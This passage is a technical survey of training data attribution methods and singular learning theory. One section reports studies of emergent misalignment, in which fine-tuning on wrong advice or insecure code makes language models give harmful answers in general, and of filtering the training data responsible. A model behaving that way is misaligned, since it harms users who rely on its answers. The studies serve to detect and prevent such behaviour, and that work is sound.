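The usual fix for flat and negative directions is to replace the Hessian with a similar matrix $G$ that has no negative curvature, then add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping of 0.1 hardly affects the result in a direction of curvature 10, but in a direction of curvature 0.01, the formula now multiplies the push by about 9 instead of 100.

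Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Juhan Bae and others for the finding that such repairs change what the formula estimates. With the repaired matrix, the estimated parameter change is the $\Delta$ that minimizes:

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2 + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z)^\top\Delta$$

The first term approximates how much $\Delta$ changes the network's predictions on its training data, and the second penalizes moving the parameters. When $\varepsilon$ is negative, the third term rewards raising the loss on $z$. The estimate therefore describes a small amount of further training in which the existing model unlearns one example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Estimating this effect may be sensible for a finished model, but nothing keeps a model retrained from scratch close to the old one, so the result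 of retraining can differ from the estimate even when the estimate is computed exactly.

### Approximations and how to score them

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017. The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which has $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. In 2023, Roger Grosse and others applied influence functions to large language models using EK-FAC, a method that approximates each layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. They judged the results mainly by reading the top-ranked training text. Sindlinger and colleagues summarize the 2023 finding as a signal driven more by surface features than by meaning.

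Reading the top examples is a weak test, because text that resembles the query looks convincing whether or not it had any effect. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a stricter one, the *linear datamodeling score*. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's actual output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
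4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over queries.

A score of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The score depends only on order, so a method whose predictions are all ten times too large can still get 1. Step 3 also assumes that effects add up, which is only approximately true even for the mean of four numbers.

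One can get a high score by brute force. A *datamodel* is a regression fitted to the outputs of retrained models, but fitting it well may take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. Park and colleagues wanted similar accuracy from a handful of models. Their method, TRAK, replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters, the same step that leads to the neural tangent kernel. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose input features are gradients, and statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression. Because there are as many features as parameters, TRAK first compresses each gradient by a random projection, which roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. The score of training example $i$ for query $z$ is:

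$$\tau_i(z) = g(z)^\top\left(\sum_j g_j g_j^\top\right)^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $g(z)$ and $g_i$ are the compressed gradients, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer on example $i$. An example scores high if its gradient resembles the query's in ways that few other examples share, and if the model hasn't fully fitted it. TRAK averages these quantities over several models trained on random subsets, then sets small scores to zero. On image classifiers and a small language model, it performed nearly as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

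*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a later theoretical study, separates TRAK's sources of error. It finds that the removal formula adds almost no error. Linearizing the network adds a lot, but the scores still distinguish highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy even this distinction. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they do not establish whether the results hold for networks large enough to fit random labels.

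### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, dropped the assumption that training reaches a minimum. Training is a long sequence of arithmetic steps, so one can apply the chain rule through every step to differentiate the final output with respect to each example's weight. In the single-step calculation of the mean, the number 10 contributes $10/8 = 1.25$ to the step, so the derivative predicts a shift of $-1.25$ on removal, which is exactly right. The classical formula gave $-2$.

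For a network, MAGIC goes through the training steps in reverse. At each step, it tracks how a small change in the parameters at that point would have altered the final output, and adds up the effect of each example in that step's batch. This requires an efficient way to reload or recompute earlier model states, which *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) supplied for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

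MAGIC predicts how a particular model would have turned out with different training data. Older methods predict the average behavior of retrained models, because they cannot foresee the effects of random choices. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, which removes the randomness from training and makes perfect prediction possible in principle.

They removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. On CIFAR-10 photographs, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while the best of the older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which the older methods got wrong by orders of magnitude. These scores are not comparable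 with those in the TRAK paper, where Park and colleagues removed half the data and averaged five models per subset. TRAK is designed to predict such averages, so testing it on a single run puts it at a disadvantage.

MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose toward 20%, because a first-order prediction gets worse far from the original dataset. The method also works only when training is *smooth*, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight produces a slightly larger change in the output. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to modify some of them. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps before starting the analysis, but then the method cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

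The other limit is computation, since each query takes three to five times as much as training the model. One query on the CIFAR-10 network took about 15 minutes on a single processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. That advantage disappears with a thousand queries, because the computation the older methods need hardly depends on the number of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the derivatives for many queries at once. Most developers would be unable to run even one query on a model that took months to pretrain.

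### A controlled test on pretraining data

Researchers who study pretraining therefore still rely on the approximations. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of them on models for which they knew which training sentences were responsible for a behavior. They picked a property, such as correct use of "himself" and "herself", then trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that had that property. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it must have learned the distinction from the deleted sentences, and a good attribution method should find them.

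The models had the architecture of GPT-2 and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The three methods were plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature; TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients; and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. Each method ranked about 5 million sentences by how much more they favored the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best method in each case:

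| Property | Best share among the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC was the most consistent method. But BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, found the right sentences for "himself" every time and matched the best method on word order in questions. It did worse elsewhere, though on facts this was partly because of the test itself. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so comparing them made BM25 search for any mention of France.

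The low shares don't prove that the methods chose the wrong sentences, because many of the other top-ranked sentences were plausible indirect evidence. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts about two entities, such as Paris and France, 66% of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one entity, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences that mentioned both as hits. But when they created the filtered text, they had also deleted sentences that mentioned just one of the two entities, unless that entity was too common. Some of the apparent misses could therefore be among the sentences whose removal erased the fact.

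Other errors do come from the method. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

Facts were also hard to trace to particular sentences. Deleting the supporting text lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and just 52 facts in one model and 261 in the other depended on it. Sindlinger and colleagues never retrained a model without the top-ranked sentences, so their experiment shows what kind of text the methods find but not how much that text mattered.

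### Which bad advice causes emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning takes hours instead of months, so researchers can check an attribution by retraining. Several groups have done this for *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained on insecure code or wrong medical advice may give harmful answers about marriage or politics. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect.

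In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied whether all the bad examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They then asked the model 44 unrelated questions, ten times each, and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 9, counting those below 3 as misaligned. To compute influence, they used the gradient that would make the badly rated answers more likely and the well-rated ones less likely. This cancels out what all the answers have in common, such as being in English.

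With the full set of career advice, about 45% of answers were misaligned. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained twelve times for each, varying the starting parameters and the order of the examples:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
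| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that recognizes harmful requests and answers. It labeled all the advice unsafe, and the researchers ranked the examples by its confidence.

The ranking was informative across its whole range. Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on successive tenths of the ranked data. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. Between these extremes, the rate generally fell as influence fell, though unevenly. Computing the scores from half of the questions and testing on all of them made no difference, which makes it less likely that the method merely found advice resembling the test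 questions.

Models trained only on the least influential advice still became misaligned, so low-influence examples can still do harm. A model trained on the least influential fifth also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad advice on the original subject slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. Part of the effect may therefore come from some examples teaching everything more strongly, including the general misbehavior.

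Paulo and colleagues could not explain why the influential examples matter. They had a language model rate each piece of advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but the correlations were moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. Which examples are influential also depends on the model. Influence scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for the other two subjects. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked, but less well than filtering it with OLMo's own.

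Plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, did almost as well as EK-FAC, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that the scores approximate the derivative at the start of this section. It is still good evidence that gradients contain information about which examples matter.

### Influence on a concept

The query can also introduce error, because an influence score for one harmful answer reflects everything in that answer, including details unrelated to the harm. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a concept. Interpretability researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. If $v$ is such a direction and $a(x;\theta)$ is the activity on prompt $x$, the method replaces the query's gradient with the gradient of $v^\top a(x;\theta)$ and leaves the rest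 of the formula unchanged.

In one example, a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity verification and freedom-of-speech laws. The features of the training data with the most influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and food under the standard method, but criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression under Concept Influence.

Kowal and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by filtering four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and retraining the models. They report that Concept Influence outperformed standard influence functions across datasets and traits. Training on the full insecure code mixture gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small subset with high influence gave a score roughly ten times higher.

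A much cruder method, which measures how strongly each training example activates the concept direction in the original model before any fine-tuning, was often competitive. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On OASST1, a real collection of conversations with a small share of toxic ones, fine-tuning on everything raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the cruder method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. However, the method sometimes failed completely when the bad data looked nothing like the resulting behavior, as with wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

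This filter does not estimate how the model would behave if an example were left out of training. So when a model trained on the filtered data behaves better, this shows that the filter is useful for choosing data, but not that the scores measure influence.

### Reinforcement learning

Most tests of attribution have used fixed training data, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution in this setting by planting a behavior with a known cause. He taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short supervised phase with ten examples created the association. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, some of the model's answers earned a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find these rewarded answers.

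These answers caused the behavior, at least in a similar earlier setup. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that triggered "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing.

The attribution methods Nautiyal tested detected the training steps in which the model was learning anything at all. Nautiyal ranked answers using the gradient of the step they came from. Of the answers the methods selected, 38% to 42% were rewarded, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, without reference to "QZXBT", gave 39% to 42%. This happened because the training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards, so a group in which all answers earn the same reward contributes no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, which made the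 gradients larger. Among only the steps in which the model was learning, every method performed at chance, which was nearly unavoidable because all the answers in a step shared one gradient.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer and measured how often a method ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it. By this stage the model said "QZXBT" in most of its answers, so an answer without it was unusual text for that model. Simply ranking answers by how probable the model found them did at least as well as any gradient method. After he corrected for this, the results depended on the run:

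| Run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 73% |
| 2 | 62% | 52% |
| 3 | 63% | 74% |

When he generated a new set of answers from the second model, its figure for direction fell from 62% to 53%, which is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Someone who had made only one run could have reported either success or failure.

The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone was more reliable. It pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, as long as the target came from answers that contained the word. In a whole answer, these few tokens are outnumbered by many others. The study has a single author and covers one small model with one planted word. For the second analysis, he had to generate new answers because the training logs did not store the text. The study is better evidence about how attribution tests can mislead than about whether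 attribution in reinforcement learning is possible.

### When the scores can be trusted

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity between texts as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Across models, methods that used the same kind of information agreed to some extent, but those that used different kinds mostly did not. Broader agreement might have given engineers a reason to trust the methods without retraining.

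Two gradient methods, influence functions with the Hessian and plain gradient similarity, had almost no average rank correlation. Yet given two training examples, one method's scores predicted quite well which of the two the other would rank higher. The methods may agree on some queries and rank the examples in reverse on others. Schoenegger and Roth's test would count both as agreement, because it fits a separate weight for each query and a negative weight reverses the ranking. An accuracy of 75% then corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. This explanation is more likely than theirs, which is that methods can agree on the relative importance of examples without agreeing on the full ranking, because a full ranking consists of such pairs. An engineer who replaced one method with the other would not know whether the ranking for a given query would stay similar or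 reverse.

Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so their comparison cannot show which method is right. There is other evidence against influence scores on language models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work in which keyword search beat influence methods at finding the source of a fact. They also cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Kowal and colleagues cite Li and others, who found in 2024 that examples with large influence scores may have a negligible effect on behavior. On Gemma-2B, the older methods could not predict the effect of random deletions at all. But in the retraining experiments of Paulo and Kowal, filtering by influence repeatedly changed a model's behavior in the predicted direction.

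Both sets of results can be correct, because filtering a large group of examples requires much less accurate scores than identifying a single responsible example. Suppose the scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with the true effects of 5,900 examples, and that the effects are normally distributed and add up. The top fifth, 1,180 examples, would then have a combined effect about 330 standard deviations (of a single example's effect) above the average for a group of that size. Random groups of 1,180 typically differ from that average by about 31, so the difference would be unmistakable after retraining. But there would still be more than a one in five chance that the highest-scoring example had a below-average effect.

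The successful filtering experiments used short fine-tuning runs, where the linear approximation is most plausible, and averaged the query over many answers. Tracing one fact through pretraining has neither advantage. MAGIC's results suggest that the older methods fail mainly because they approximate the derivative badly, since the exact derivative predicts the effects of small deletions almost perfectly. This accuracy has been shown only for small models and fine-tuning, and for random deletions rather than the few examples an engineer would most like to identify.

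If a fine-tuned chatbot invents court cases, an engineer can use influence scores to identify training examples that may be responsible, then retrain without them. For comparison, she should also retrain without a random group of the same size and without the group that a keyword search would pick, repeating each run with several random seeds. If the chatbot stops inventing cases only when the high-scoring examples are removed, she has traced the failure to training data. If the failure comes from pretraining, this test is too expensive because it means repeating pretraining. She could run it on a smaller model, but the most influential examples may differ between models.

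## Singular learning theory and the geometry of trained networks

Influence methods use damping to get around flat directions, along which a network's parameters can move without changing the loss. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* treats these directions as important information about the network. It replaces the parameter count in some classical formulas with a smaller number that depends on the shape of the loss around a solution.

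### Why the textbook formula needs a single best setting

Statisticians often compare models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for the number of parameters to the loss on the data. For a model with $d$ parameters and an average log loss of $L_n$ on $n$ examples, the score is $nL_n + \frac d2 \ln n$, and lower is better.

The penalty comes from a Bayesian calculation with a prior $\varphi(w)$ over parameter settings $w$. The *free energy* is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the data, averaged over the prior:

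$$F_n = -\ln \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the case in which one parameter setting is best and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. After $n$ examples, the settings that still fit well lie within a distance of about $1/\sqrt n$ of the best one. The prior probability of a ball that size in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $n^{-d/2}$, so its negative logarithm grows as $\frac d2 \ln n$. Each parameter adds $\frac12 \ln n$ to the score because the data have to determine its value.

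A model is *regular* if different parameter settings always define different functions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions to first order. Otherwise it is *singular*, as neural networks are. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. The *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small parameter changes in each direction, is then zero in those directions. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that BIC and similar criteria cannot be applied directly to singular models.

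The small Inception network from the random-label experiment shows how far off BIC can be. It has 1,649,402 parameters and was trained on 50,000 images, so the penalty is about 8.9 million, or 178 per image. Guessing uniformly among ten categories has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ per image and no parameter penalty. BIC would therefore rank guessing above a network that classifies 86% of new images correctly.

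### Counting good settings by volume

Watanabe's replacement for $d/2$ comes from asking how many parameter settings are nearly as good as the best. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all settings with a population risk within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, under fairly general conditions:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

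The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. The whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, matters less.

Take two parameters, each between $-1$ and $1$. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second parameter has no effect. The good settings form a strip of area $4\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Levine gives a third example, $w_1^2w_2^2$, which is the squared error of a network that multiplies its two parameters when the right answer is zero. Its good settings form a cross around the two axes. The exponent is again $1/2$, but the multiplicity is 2, so the area has an extra logarithm. The table shows what share of the square each region fills:

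| Loss | $\lambda$ | Share with loss below 0.01 | Share with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
| $w_1^2$ | 1/2 | 10% | 1% |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 1/2 | 33% | 5.6% |

In a regular model $\lambda = d/2$, so one can read $2\lambda$ as an effective number of parameters, which need not be a whole number. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds only 1/4 to $\lambda$, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary curved direction and 0 for a flat one. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe $\lambda$ as the number of bits needed to halve the excess loss when it is already small.

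Training rarely finds the best parameters, so Edmund Lau and others defined a *local learning coefficient*, which uses only the volume near a particular local minimum. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), they proved that smooth changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. For example, measuring a parameter in different units would change the curvature of the loss but not this coefficient.

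### When a more complicated solution takes over

Near a solution with coefficient $\lambda$, the free energy is approximately:

$$F_n \approx nL_n + \lambda \ln n$$

This is the BIC formula with $\lambda$ in place of $d/2$. For the Inception network to do better than random guessing under this formula with a training loss near zero, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 10,600, while $d/2$, half the network's parameter count, is about 825,000.

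The formula also gives an estimate of the expected loss on new data. The free energy equals the total log loss of a Bayesian who predicts each example from the ones before it. Each new example raises $\lambda\ln n$ by about $\lambda/n$, so the Bayesian's expected loss on that example exceeds the lowest possible loss by about $\lambda/n$. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 100,000 examples, the excess is 0.01. This is an average for large $n$ and, unlike a generalization bound, has no stated probability of holding.

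The Bayesian *posterior* weights each parameter setting by its prior probability times $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, so the total weight near a solution is $e^{-F_n}$. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B, but a coefficient higher by 10. A has the lower free energy when:

$$0.01\,n > 10 \ln n$$

This happens after about 9,100 examples. The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on the difference. With 8,000 examples the odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favor of B, and with 10,000 they are about 2,700 to 1 in favor of A. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can move the switch. If they favored B by 5, for instance, the switch would come about 560 examples later.

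When two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian posterior favors the one with the lower learning coefficient $\lambda$, and its advantage grows with the amount of data. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ gives odds of about 10,000 to 1. This could matter for safety, since two solutions that do equally well in training may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers use singular learning theory to predict sudden changes during training. A network should first settle into a simple solution with a high loss, then jump to a more complex one with a lower loss, so the loss falls in steps as the learning coefficient rises. But the calculation describes how a Bayesian learner changes as it receives more examples, whereas a network may train on the same dataset throughout. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient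 descent finds.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and others estimate $\lambda$ by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones, $w^*$, and averaging their loss:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The sampler draws each setting $w$ with probability proportional to $\exp\big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\big)$, where $\beta$ is usually $1/\ln n$ and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the samples closer to $w^*$. The estimate works because samples weighted by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$ have an average excess loss of $\lambda/(n\beta)$ when the volume of settings with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Each ordinary curved direction adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to this average, and a flat direction adds nothing.

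The pull toward $w^*$ distorts this count. For a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$, the estimate is:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i + \gamma}$$

With $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 100$, a direction of curvature 1 counts as 0.45, close to the correct 0.5. A direction of curvature 0.01 should also count as 0.5, but counts as only 0.045. The user's settings therefore determine how steep a direction must be to count for close to 0.5.

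Drawing the samples is also difficult. The standard method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small gradient steps and adds random noise to each. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing proofs of its accuracy assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum. Even a deep linear network, which only multiplies matrices together, violates this assumption. With $N$ layers, its loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient grows too fast when $N > 1$.

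Deep linear networks are still useful because mathematicians can calculate their learning coefficients exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland used them to test five samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters. The best sampler was a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that such samplers can recover real information about local geometry, although no theorem yet explains why.

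For most networks, no exact learning coefficient is known against which to check sampled estimates. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell whether a sampler has run long enough and computationally demanding to tune its settings. The paper's algorithm always finds the exact coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables. Kurumadani derived upper bounds on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer, which could at least reveal estimates that are too high.

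### Small transformers and the response to data

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. Its main components are *attention heads*, which move information between positions in a text, and *MLPs*, which process each position separately. Kurumadani describes experiments in which Jesse Hoogland and others estimated the coefficient throughout the training of transformers. Changes in the coefficient marked developmental stages, many of which coincided with changes in the network's behavior and internal structure. George Wang and others varied the parameters of one attention head at a time and used the resulting coefficients to track how the heads took on different roles.

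A coefficient can show that a component has changed, but it doesn't say which data were responsible. *Susceptibilities*, the subject of *Structural Inference* (2025), link the two. Suppose a researcher samples settings for one head and keeps the rest of the network fixed. For each sample she records the rise in average loss, $\phi$, and the loss on one particular token, $\ell$. The susceptibility of the head to that token is:

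$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell - L)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over all tokens. Giving the token more weight in the training data makes settings that predict it badly less likely. If $\phi$ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls by an amount given by the covariance. The researcher can therefore use a single set of samples to estimate the effect of many small changes to the data.

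Doing this for every head and many tokens produces a table of numbers. A standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition, then pairs groups of tokens with the groups of heads they affect. In a language model with 3 million parameters, one pair matched repeated patterns in the text with the *induction circuit*, a set of heads that continues such patterns. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, this circuit predicts "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

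In 2025, Philipp Kreer and others proposed *Bayesian influence functions*, which apply the same idea to training data attribution. They replace $\phi$ with the quantity an engineer wants to explain, such as the loss on a failed query, and use its covariance with the loss on a training example, which avoids the inverse Hessian. For a regular model, they give nearly the same answer as classical influence functions. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the posterior for the mean is centered at 4 with a variance of 1/4. The covariance between the mean and the loss on the number 10 is $(4-10)/4 = -1.5$, which predicts that removing the 10 will shift the mean by $-1.5$, the same shift the classical formula predicts.

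The methods differ when the loss is not quadratic, because the samples reflect its actual shape over a small region, while the Hessian describes only the curvature at one point. But Bayesian influence functions need good samples, so they have the same problems with sampler settings and convergence as the coefficient.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse. They start from a desired change in the network's internal structure and calculate which change in the data should produce it, an approach they call *patterning*. If $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change $dh$ in the weights of the data changes the measured structure by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. The smallest change in the data that comes closest to a target is then:

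$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse for matrices that don't have one. Some targets cannot be reached, because no reweighting of the available data affects them.

The first experiment was on the induction circuit in the model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the circuit made it form earlier in training, while giving them less weight made it form later or not at all.

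The second test used a small transformer trained to classify strings of brackets. It could classify the training strings perfectly by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules disagree on a string such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is not nested. According to the free energy formula, the posterior favors the algorithm with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training string affected each algorithm's coefficient, then changed the data to raise the coefficient of the algorithm they didn't want. The strings whose effects on the two coefficients differed most were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Retraining on the modified data changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

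Both are interventions on training, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation between a coefficient and a behavior. They also give some support to what Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis, that Bayesian theory can be used for networks trained by gradient descent. But the models were small, the bracket task was artificial, and both algorithms were known in advance. A developer who wants to prevent a failure in a large model would first have to find the structure that causes it.

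### A test at a billion parameters

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the geometry agrees with what interpretability researchers find by other means. If a component contributes more to a task, removing it should reduce performance more, and small changes to its parameters should raise the loss faster.

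They identified three obstacles to testing this in a large language model. Earlier studies at this scale had no independently identified mechanism to compare the geometry with. Nobody had established how far the sampler could move the parameters before it was effectively measuring a different model. Near a trained solution, any estimate of the coefficient consists of ordinary curvature plus corrections, so testing whether the theory adds anything requires computing both.

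To address the first obstacle, Ji and colleagues chose a task with a known algorithm. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, was given strings with four kinds of nested brackets and had to predict each closing bracket. A program can solve this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Pythia's top prediction was correct at about 60% of these positions, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there.

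They then looked for the circuit without using any geometry. They assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs by switching components off and restoring them, among other tests. These 26 work in five stages, from encoding the token and updating the stack to choosing the closing bracket. As a check, they removed the part of the internal activity that represented the stack, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

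The second obstacle was serious. Under the settings of their first SGLD survey, the sampled weights ended up away from their trained values by several times the typical size of a weight. When the sampler varied the whole model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, nearly the 10.8 that random guessing over the vocabulary would give. With the standard settings of a public library, the samples still left the region in which predictions stay the same. The sampler also kept training the model on the bracket strings, so the loss usually fell below its starting value and the estimated coefficient was negative in at least 21 of 24 conditions. A pull toward the trained values strong enough to keep the samples close outweighed the loss, so the samples reflected only the prior.

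Ji and colleagues therefore explicitly defined the allowed region as one where predictions, loss and accuracy could change only slightly, and no group of weights could move by more than half its typical size. They measured the loss relative to the model's own predictions, which makes the trained parameters an exact minimum. To address the third obstacle, they computed the curvature of all 144 components at all 154 saved checkpoints from Pythia's training, and measured what was left over on the same samples.

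At the end of training, the estimated coefficient partly agreed with the damage from removing components, with a rank correlation of 0.64 over all components. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and slightly negative among attention heads. The estimates also depended on the parameter scaling and the sample radius, which do not affect the true coefficient. When both were changed, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56.

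Ji and colleagues also asked whether the geometry and the effect of removal changed at the same points in training. The table shows the median correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next, after they controlled for overall loss, the size of the weights and the stage of training:

| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the typical component's effect |
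|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature follows a trend shared by the whole model, so it provides little information about an individual component. Sensitivity to scaling is specific to the component, but its high correlation is unsurprising because scaling is nearly a small version of removal, which scales the output to zero.

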